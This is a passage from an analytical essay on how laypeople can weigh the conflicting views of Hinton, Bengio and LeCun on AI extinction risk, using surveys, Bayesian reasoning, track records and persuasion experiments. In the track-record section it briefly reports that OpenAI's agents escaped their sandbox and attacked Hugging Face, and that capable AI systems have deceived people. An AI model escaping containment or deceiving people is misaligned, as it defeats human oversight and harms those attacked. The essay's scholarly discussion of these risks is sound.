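The wording of the question affects the answer. AI Impacts gave random groups of respondents different versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports a median of 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing such an outcome, and 10% when it was about people's inability to control future AI causing it. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Each person saw only one version, so the inconsistency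 is in the group's answers, not any individual's. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

The forecasts of when AI will match humans have the same problem. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of doing every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The preprint also cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some unlikely events as examples.

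For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, called the results a corrective to media hype about extinction.

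The question asked for a single worry, so the 3.4% who named existential risk can't be read as the share of researchers who take it seriously. No topic got more than 11%. Bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%) came only slightly ahead of existential risk, and it would be odd to conclude that AI researchers don't care about privacy. Another 4.0% of answers mentioned alignment and control, which is close to what Hinton and Bengio fear. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about the fake videos circulating now. Many researchers think an AI catastrophe is possible but few name it as their main worry, so the two surveys are compatible.

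Each survey also has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its extinction questions, and O'Donovan's team noted that the group focuses on existential risk. People who share that focus might also be keener to take part. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". It also reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5%, which is good evidence that worried volunteers didn't produce the result.

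AI Impacts in turn criticised the London survey for its response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, a rate of 4.3%.

Newer surveys haven't settled the matter. O'Donovan's team cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That supports LeCun's technical forecast. In Field's much smaller survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. All of these researchers answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and some may have changed their minds since.

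### Why two experts can count for less than two

Hinton and Bengio outnumber the one laureate who disagrees with them, but that matters less than it seems to. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence that the guru is right, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong.

Goldman works this out with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief:

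odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a novice initially gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that advanced AI seriously threatens human control. Suppose also that an expert like Hinton would have a 60% chance of raising the alarm if the claim were true and a 20% chance if it were false. His alarm then triples the novice's odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If Bengio is equally reliable and reached his view entirely on his own, his alarm triples the odds again to 9 to 4, or 69%.

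Now suppose Bengio only follows Hinton. Once Hinton has raised the alarm, Bengio joins him with 90% probability whether or not the claim is true. His agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the novice should stay at 43%.

Hinton's and Bengio's judgments are probably only partly independent. They read the same papers and became alarmed within weeks of each other, after seeing the same language models. But Hinton was alarmed mainly by how digital networks share knowledge, while Bengio has thought more about how training gives a machine goals, so each might catch an error that the other missed. If Bengio would agree with Hinton 80% of the time when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, his agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.6, and the novice's estimate ends up at 55%.

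LeCun's dissent also changes the novice's estimate. An independent expert with the same reliability would stay calm 40% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so the dissent halves the odds and lowers the estimate from 55% to 38%, still well above the initial 20%. In this example LeCun's opinion outweighs Bengio's because it is more independent. But the numbers are invented, and LeCun shares much of his colleagues' background, so in reality he is also only partly independent.

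The same caution applies to the surveys. Thousands of AI researchers who read the same papers and follow the same arguments online don't provide thousands of separate pieces of evidence, whichever side they take.

### Who chooses to study the risk

People who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety, and a made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 young computer scientists already believe in the danger, and that 20% of them go into AI safety, compared with 2% of the others. The field gains 20 believers and 18 others, so more than half of its recruits held the view before doing any research on it.

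Field's figures are consistent with this explanation. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But the figures would look much the same if studying the risk convinced people that it is real. Selection also affects industry, because somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone is less likely to take a job making it more powerful. So the alarm of safety researchers and the calm of industry researchers are both weaker evidence than they seem.

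An audience can be even more self-selected. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked attendees for the probability of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, in nearly the same words that AI Impacts had used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to AI progress since 2023 and small changes in the question.

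The laureates' views are useful evidence because none of them went into AI out of fear of it. Hinton and Bengio spent decades building neural networks before they became alarmed, so selection into the safety field can't explain their views. But journalists also select which views the public hears, since they cover famous scientists who change their minds and usually don't cover those who look at the same arguments and stay calm.

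### What each man stands to gain

Money can influence researchers who think they are being honest. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He considers it reasonable to trust an expert less if that expert has a strong interest in one answer and the rival expert has none. Here all three men have interests, so it helps to ask what each man's interests would lead him to say, and whether he said it.

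LeCun worked for Meta from 2013 to 2025. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama language models, so rules against releasing powerful models would have hurt it badly. An employee serving Meta's interests would have told the public that AI was safe, that open release was good and that language models had a great future. LeCun made the first two claims, but he kept saying that language models did not have a great future while Meta was spending billions on them. He was clearly willing to contradict Meta. He also didn't change his mind about existential risk when he left, so his salary is a poor explanation for that view.

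His new financial interest is at least as strong. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that his company, AMI Labs, was seeking €500 million from investors at a valuation of about €3 billion. The company is worth that much only if language models have serious limits and his alternative can overcome them. He also competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for investors and staff, which is a reason to discount his remarks that those companies are deluded or careless. But he held these technical views for years before he started the company.

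Hinton and two of his students sold their small company to Google for $44 million at the end of 2012. When he left Google in 2023, he said at a conference that he would keep his investment in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, partly because the people there were friends of his. Owning shares in an AI company gives him a reason to tell people how powerful AI is, which he does. But he also asks governments to make companies prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. A shareholder would be unlikely to ask for this, since it would delay the companies and cost them money. He also began to express his worries in March 2023, while Google was still paying him.

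Bengio has an interest in the research he now leads at LawZero. Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, all longtime supporters of work on existential risk. They would be unlikely to go on paying for a guardrail against rogue AI if Bengio decided that AI wouldn't go rogue. This gives him a reason to keep saying that the danger is real and that his approach can reduce it, and he says both. However, he signed the call for a pause in March 2023, more than two years before he launched LawZero. His earlier interests would have favored playing down the danger, since in 2016 he co-founded Element AI, a company that sold AI systems to businesses.

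Reputation may matter more to these men than money. Hinton is now famous for his warnings and LeCun for dismissing them, and either would find it embarrassing to admit a mistake. Hinton and Bengio publicly admitted one in 2023, when they gave up a view that suited them. LeCun has not done the same in public, though it would be unfair to hold this against him if he was right all along.

None of the three seems to have adopted his position because somebody paid him to. Their interests are a better reason to doubt particular claims, such as LeCun's about his competitors or Bengio's about how promising LawZero's approach is.

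### Past predictions

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence. A layperson who can't judge a claim when an expert makes it can sometimes check it easily later. For example, only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anybody in the city that day can look up and see. All three laureates have made predictions about AI that people can now check.

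Hinton's best-known failed prediction was about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016, he said that people should stop training them because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Both periods are now over, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In May 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

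Hinton did better in May 2015, when he told *The Guardian* that computers would have something like common sense within a decade. Most people who used a chatbot in 2025 would probably say he was about right. But his estimate to Bostrom, which he has since abandoned, dates from the same year. His record suggests that he is good at predicting what neural networks will learn to do, but much worse at predicting how long it will take and how it will affect a workplace. His prediction about radiologists went wrong partly because they do much more than look at images. A forecast of human extinction also depends on predicting how AI's abilities will affect the world, and Hinton's record gives little reason to trust him on that.

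LeCun made an excellent prediction in 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake, in which the cake itself was learning from unlabelled data, the icing was learning from human labels, and the cherry was learning from rewards. Companies later trained their language models in much this way, using most of the computing power to predict ordinary text.

LeCun was much less successful at predicting what language models would be unable to do. On a podcast in January 2022 he gave the example of an object on a table. Everybody knows that if you push the table, the object moves with it, but he believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By early 2023 OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. The models may have read about his example by then, but they could also answer similar questions about other objects. His bet that language models of the current type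 would disappear by 2028 also looks poor.

Bengio has made fewer bold predictions, so fewer have failed. In a lecture in December 2019, he argued that deep learning needed new ingredients before it could reason step by step. Within three years, developers got much of this reasoning from larger versions of the same kind of model by asking them to write out their steps. In July 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. That summer he gave a 95% chance that superhuman AI would arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody can score that forecast until at least 2028.

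All three laureates underestimated language models, LeCun for the longest. He is unconcerned about AI risk because he thinks these models are limited, so a novice has good reason to discount his claims about what they will never do.

Very few of these predictions are about danger. In 2023 LeCun expected developers to test early systems safely in a sandbox, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs. Hinton and Bengio expected that capable systems would deceive people to reach their goals, and some have. The worried laureates have predicted better on this small sample, but a hacked company is much less serious than the end of human control, and a general warning that something may go wrong is hard to prove false.

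The extinction forecasts themselves will be almost impossible to score, because nobody would be left to score them if humanity died out, and both Hinton and LeCun could say they were right if it survived. Hinton gave humanity an 80% to 90% chance of still being here in 2054, and LeCun gave it about 100%.

One could turn instead to people who are good at forecasting in general, but a good record on elections and wars doesn't seem to carry over very well to AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Their median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts in the same study, which looks like strong support for LeCun. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, later checked some of its short-term questions. The superforecasters had given a 2.3%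 chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

### Can laypeople apply these tests?

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't use Goldman's tests as he hoped, because applying them properly takes expertise. Agreement among experts counts only if they are independent enough, but scientists have to rely on one another's work, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on it too much. Both sides of a dispute usually have interests that could bias them, and it takes inside knowledge to tell whose are more corrupting. Track records are no easier to judge when the experts dispute what counts as success. Levy thinks a novice who tries to settle such questions is doing much the same thing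 as an epistemic trespasser, and is at least as unreliable.

He says people use these tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a news channel will trust the experts it invites. If the original trust is misplaced, checking credentials and funding won't correct it.

Much of this applies to the laureates. The calculation about Hinton and Bengio needed a figure for how independent they are, which a layperson could only guess. Someone who already distrusts technology companies will see AMI Labs as a serious conflict of interest and LawZero as a charity, while someone who distrusts effective altruism will see the serious conflict in LawZero instead.

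Levy's case is weaker on dated public predictions. A non-expert can see that hospitals still employ radiologists, or that a chatbot can say what happens to a cup when you push the table. Levy answers that disputes don't usually last when the record is so easy to check. He seems to be right about AI. Hardly anybody still argues about whether language models can hold a conversation, and the dispute has moved on to questions that nobody can check yet.

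Levy would rather improve the signals that people rely on, so that reliable sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. The International AI Safety Report is an attempt at something like this, but Bengio chairs it, so readers who doubt him may also doubt the report.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen explains why expertise is harder for laypeople to judge in some subjects than in others. In an obvious domain, anyone can see whether the experts succeed, because repaired cars start and planes rarely crash. In a subtle domain, only experts can tell good work from bad, though a layperson may still be able to judge it through its links with an obvious one. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. A subtle domain without such links is a cognitive island, where only an expert can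 identify the experts. Nguyen suggests morality and art as likely examples.

Building AI is an obvious domain in this sense, because anybody can try a chatbot, but judging whether a future AI would escape human control is a subtle one. The success of chatbots is a reason to trust people who understand neural networks, but that includes all three laureates, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. AI risk is probably what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, or near-island. Experiments on how models behave, and incidents that outsiders can investigate, are gradually making the risk easier to judge.

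The danger on an island is what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. Suppose a man who finds talk of an AI takeover silly decides that LeCun is the sensible expert. He takes LeCun's word on who else is worth reading, and after a year he is far more certain. A woman who finds the danger plausible starts with Hinton and becomes just as certain of the opposite. Neither was lazy or dishonest, but they had only their first impressions to choose by, and everything they read afterwards came from the expert they had chosen. Readers can partly protect themselves by asking each expert which opponent he takes most seriously and reading that person next.

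### What the disagreement itself shows

Some people take the split between the laureates as a sign that AI risk research is an immature science. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described how young sciences often consist of rival schools that argue about fundamentals until some achievement gives them a common starting point. AI risk research fits this description quite well, because its researchers don't agree on how to calculate the chance of a catastrophe or on which experiments would matter most.

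In a mature science, new evidence also tends to bring researchers' views closer together. The median respondent to AI Impacts' surveys gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% probability in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI changed enormously over that period. The three laureates have seen far more capable systems since 2015, yet their views have moved further apart.

The field's immaturity may not fully explain the disagreement, since even scientists in an advanced field can't say much about machines that nobody has built. Whatever the cause, two people with the same training and much the same evidence have arrived at estimates of roughly 15% and roughly zero. At least one of them is badly wrong, and a novice who can't tell which should not be confident in either number.

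Some people cite that uncertainty as a reason to wait for better science before acting. Even if a novice trusts LeCun nine times as much as Hinton, the weighted average of their estimates is a 1.5% chance of extinction within 30 years, or about one in 2,000 each year. US regulators' guideline for serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core, a far less terrible accident, is one in 10,000 a year. LeCun could rightly object that averaging doesn't turn Hinton's guess into a measurement, but his own figure is also a guess.

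## Do famous scientists change what the public believes about AI risk?

Famous scientists can get people to think about AI risk and can also persuade them to believe particular claims about it. There is fairly good evidence that they have gotten people to think about it. There is much less evidence on whether they have changed what people believe, because researchers have mostly tested whether warnings are persuasive and hardly ever whether it matters who gives them.

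### How AI risk got onto the agenda

Existential risk from AI became a popular subject in 2014, years before Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public about it. In May of that year, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek published an article in *The Independent*, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history", as a University of Nottingham blog post recounts. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" that autumn, and in December Hawking told the BBC that it could end mankind. By then, Musk's and Hawking's remarks and Nick Bostrom's new book on superintelligence had "the media buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

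Two researchers in Brazil studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to learn when and how users began to associate AI with risk. They drew on the theory of the social amplification of risk, which holds that people hear about most dangers second-hand, and that journalists, experts and acquaintances can make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass the news on. They found that users mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this idea began to spread quickly around the end of 2014. No AI disaster had happened to cause the change, so they attributed it to experts who had spoken out.

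The timing fits, but it doesn't show whose words mattered. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom were all in the news within a few months of one another, and the researchers did not trace how the idea spread between users. Hawking had given much the same warning in May, apparently without causing a similar rise, so his fame was probably not enough by itself. Twitter users are also not typical of the public, and people who post about a danger may not believe in it.

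Most of these early voices had less authority on AI than the three laureates. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, studied the prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs who warned about AI between 2014 and 2018, and called their knowledge of it questionable. Russell is an obvious exception, but Hawking, a cosmologist, and Musk, who ran a car company and a rocket company, drew attention to AI risk without being experts on AI.

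Public awareness of AI risk was rising before Hinton left Google in May 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, twice asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. About 7% mentioned AI in December 2022 and about 12% in April 2023, according to *AI x-risk in the news*, the Observatory's summary of its second study. The first group included Dutch people and the second was entirely American, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The most likely cause of the rise is ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. At least 80% of the second group had heard of it.

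Later warnings brought a short burst of interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, plotted worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from 2021 to 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but were low even then. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, so the peak can't be attributed to the laureates alone. The British government's AI safety summit that November made little difference to searches.

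Many people agree with the statement but give the subject little priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement's wording. But in June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Both surveys predate Jacob Coxon's warning and Hinton's interviews in autumn 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

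### Whom journalists quote

The ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in 30 years of American and British coverage of AI, according to an analysis cited in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). Only 6% of the experts were women, and journalists favoured experts from industry over academics. This partly supports Meredith Whittaker's complaint that people ignored the women who warned about AI until a "father" of the field warned about it too.

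The reporting is also concentrated. Ryazanov and colleagues cite another analysis, which found that one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles about AI in four outlets over 11 years. Metz also broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google. A scientist whom a few such reporters know and trust can reach a very large audience.

Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They used software to label what was happening in each sentence that mentioned AI, such as someone making a statement or giving a warning. After the launch, coverage increased tenfold, centred more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger.

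The articles run to the end of May 2023, so the later half includes both Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction. The famous warnings probably changed the coverage, and journalists probably also sought out famous people because ChatGPT had made AI a big story, but this timing makes it hard to separate the two effects.

### Do warnings change beliefs?

People who read or watch a warning about AI usually become more worried, at least for a few minutes. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the Observatory's first study, in which 500 American and Dutch participants each saw one of ten articles or videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before to 20.3% after.

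The study had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from the questioning itself. People who watch a video about the end of humanity and then get the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers expect. The Observatory also reported that 40% of participants became more aware of the risk, meaning that AI moved up their list of likely causes of extinction or appeared on it for the first time. This figure doesn't subtract the people who moved AI down. If a video had no effect, but 30% of viewers changed their lists because they were guessing both times, half of them might move AI up. The video would then appear to have made 15% of its viewers more aware of the risk.

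Two of the ten items featured Hawking. One, a CNN video, did especially well, and a reader of Otto's post suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. The other item, a CNBC article, was mostly about Hawking, and its results were unremarkable. With only 50 people per item, the differences could also be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that Hawking's name persuaded people.

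The follow-up study in April 2023 supports the same conclusion. It tested seven items on 350 American participants. An article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years but has no university degree, raised the average estimate most, by 11 percentage points. Another *Time* article, by Otto Barten of the Observatory and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by only about 4 points, although Yampolskiy is a professor. *AI x-risk in the news* suggests that well-known speakers and trusted outlets made some items more effective, but the Observatory didn't test this separately. The evidence on trust was mixed, since a video from Fox News raised the average estimate about as much as an article in *The Economist*, although fewer participants trusted Fox News.

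The experiment closest to a test of Hinton's influence appears in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no effect. To check that a text could change people's minds in one sitting, the researchers gave another group of 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI, one of them about Hinton's departure from Google. This group came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their answers on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they hadn't.

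The result was inconclusive on the question closest to Hinton's warning, whether people might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues used different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change. Everyone in the group also read all three articles, and no one read a version without Hinton's name, so his effect can't be isolated.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

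The best evidence on whether the messenger matters comes from an experiment about AI and the environment. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a paper published by the IZA institute in Bonn, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and two read that AI's own electricity use could rival that of a whole country. The two texts in each pair were almost identical, but one credited the information to scientists and the other to a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

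Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with the group that read nothing, the good news raised ratings by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and 20.7 when it came from the news. The bad news lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points. So the ratings depended heavily on the content and hardly at all on the messenger. Among all the outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger affected only how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it.

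This is good evidence that the word "scientist" adds little to a message of this kind, but the finding may not apply to Hinton. The texts did not name or picture the scientists, or mention any prizes. The news article was also reporting scientific findings, so its readers could reasonably assume a scientist was behind it. Both texts were full of figures, such as 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which seem reliable whoever reports them. A forecast of extinction depends much more on judgment, so people may care more about who makes it.

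Credibility seems to matter in some form. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, identifies fear and the credibility of the message as the key factors in making people see AI as risky. But people can find a message credible because it is well argued, even if they have never heard of the speaker.

### Hinton's change of mind as a message

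Journalists often present Hinton as a man who regrets his life's work. This makes his warning a conversion message, in which a speaker says they used to believe the opposite. Such a speaker might be unusually persuasive, because admitting a mistake is embarrassing and few people do it without a good reason.

*Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea using a talk by Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later came to support them. 727 American adults each watched one of three clips. In the first, Lynas made the case for the crops. In the second, he described his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones. The third added his explanation of how he had changed his mind.

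Viewers of the two conversion clips rated Lynas's arguments 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than viewers of the first clip did, but they did not find him more credible. People who found the arguments stronger thought better of the crops. The longer explanation in the third clip made no difference.

The effect on attitudes was small. *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the institute behind the study, calls the conversion clips more influential than plain advocacy. But the separate effects in the study's tables add up to a gain of only about 0.08 for the second clip and 0.13 for the third, on a scale where people typically differed from the average by 0.75.

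It is also unclear whether Lynas's conversion was responsible. The second and third clips raised objections to the crops and answered them, which tends to make speakers more persuasive whether or not they have changed sides. More than half of those who saw the first clip believed that Lynas had changed his mind, although he didn't mention it there. Lyons and colleagues asked about the crops before asking about the arguments, so some people may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked the conclusion.

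Taken at face value, the experiment suggests that Hinton's story of changing his mind helps him persuade people when it leads them to his reasons. He gave those reasons in his *Toronto Life* interview, much as Lynas gave his own in his talk. A headline saying that the godfather of AI regrets his work reports that change of mind without his argument, and the experiment gives no reason to think that such a headline would persuade anybody.

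But Hinton's case differs from Lynas's in three ways. Lynas went from opposing a technology to supporting it, and Lyons and colleagues warn that a switch in the opposite direction may have a different effect. Lynas also moved towards the scientific consensus on the safety of the crops, whereas AI researchers have no consensus on extinction. And he was giving up a campaign, while Hinton was warning about something he had helped to build, which might well make people trust him more. Two experiments from the 1970s found that audiences thought better of converts. In one, people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against drink.

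### A speaker without a famous prize

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has not won a Turing Award or a Nobel Prize. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and then took questions. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from about 50% to about 70%.

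The change in the median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range, while the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, may have felt some pressure to agree with it, and made up only about half of the audience. Soares also co-wrote the paper about the event.

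Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Most of the public is more like the first group, so a speaker with an audience of millions could have a larger effect than the average suggests.

The event shows that a speaker can move an audience without a laureate's fame. A laureate might still have moved the audience more, but nobody ran the same event with Hinton. When Bengio and LeCun faced each other in the Munk Debate, the vote moved by 4% at most, but each side had a laureate.

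### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object to famous scientists' warnings because they get attention. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this passage. Margaret Mitchell had made a similar complaint about Hinton a few weeks before the editorial.

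Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about AI's present harms, as would be expected if people's worry about AI is limited. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none.

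In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their belief in present harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the effect on belief in a catastrophe was about the same size (0.25 points), but the effect on belief in present harms was smaller and could have been chance. In every group, participants considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

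One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in the larger third experiment, the effect disappeared.

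This is strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes individuals stop caring about bias. The critics could reply that they also worry about newspaper space, research money and politicians' time, which are limited. An editor who puts Hinton on the front page has to leave out another story, and a survey of readers can't settle that part of the complaint.

Extinction may draw less public attention than other AI risks. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last of the six themes. The exact ranking deserves some caution because the team chose the messages itself and wants campaigners to talk about jobs and children. But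 Hoes and Gilardi also found that people worry more about present harms than about existential risk.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied whether a message about AI risk carried a laureate's name. One study of warnings changed the speaker while keeping the text nearly the same, but it used unnamed scientists. The other studies either changed the text along with the speaker or did not change the speaker.

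Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Hundreds of people signed the May 2023 statement, so researchers could truthfully attribute the same sentence to different signatories. One group would read it as the view of Geoffrey Hinton, described as a Nobel laureate, and a second as the view of a little-known professor who also signed. A third would read it without a name. A fourth would read Hinton's version followed by LeCun's dismissal, to show how much of Hinton's effect remains when an expert of comparable standing disputes the claim. All participants would then estimate the risk and say whether they had already heard of Hinton. A month later they would estimate the risk again.

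The groups would have to be much larger than the Observatory's because people's estimates of extinction risk vary widely. If estimates typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points and Hinton's name raises them by an average of 3 points, researchers would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 50 people per group, they would probably miss it.

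This design makes everybody read the message, so it can't detect whether fame attracts more readers. Outside an experiment, most people never see a warning from an unknown professor. The researchers could also show people a page of ordinary headlines, with Hinton's name in one of them for half the participants, and count how many open the article. If his name doubled the number of readers but made none of them more likely to agree, his fame would still change public opinion, because more people would read the argument.

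## Do policymakers defer to famous scientists on AI risk?

Politicians often invite famous scientists to talk about AI risk and often quote them. Deference would mean taking a position because a laureate held it, and it is much harder to find a politician who did that.

A politician can do four things with an eminent scientist:

- Invite the scientist to speak, which commits the politician to nothing.
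- Quote the scientist's words or figures, usually to support a general point.
- Adopt a proposal that the scientist has made.
- Use the scientist's name to support a decision already made.

Only adopting a scientist's idea can be a sign of deference, and even then the politician may have found the argument convincing or heard the same idea from someone else. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations. If a senator introduced a bill a month before meeting Hinton, the meeting didn't cause the bill. Another useful test is whether the politician would have acted differently if the scientist had said the opposite.

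### Washington in 2023

The week he left Google, Hinton said the White House had asked for his advice, Royle (2023) reported in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Hinton may have contributed to that order, but so may a film Biden watched. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president found more to worry about after seeing a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain.

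On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists five senators as present. Press Herald reported that the chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wanted ideas for regulating AI. He was already convinced that regulation was necessary. He opened by criticising AI companies' recent voluntary commitments to the White House as unspecific and unenforceable, according to *The Future is Here*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

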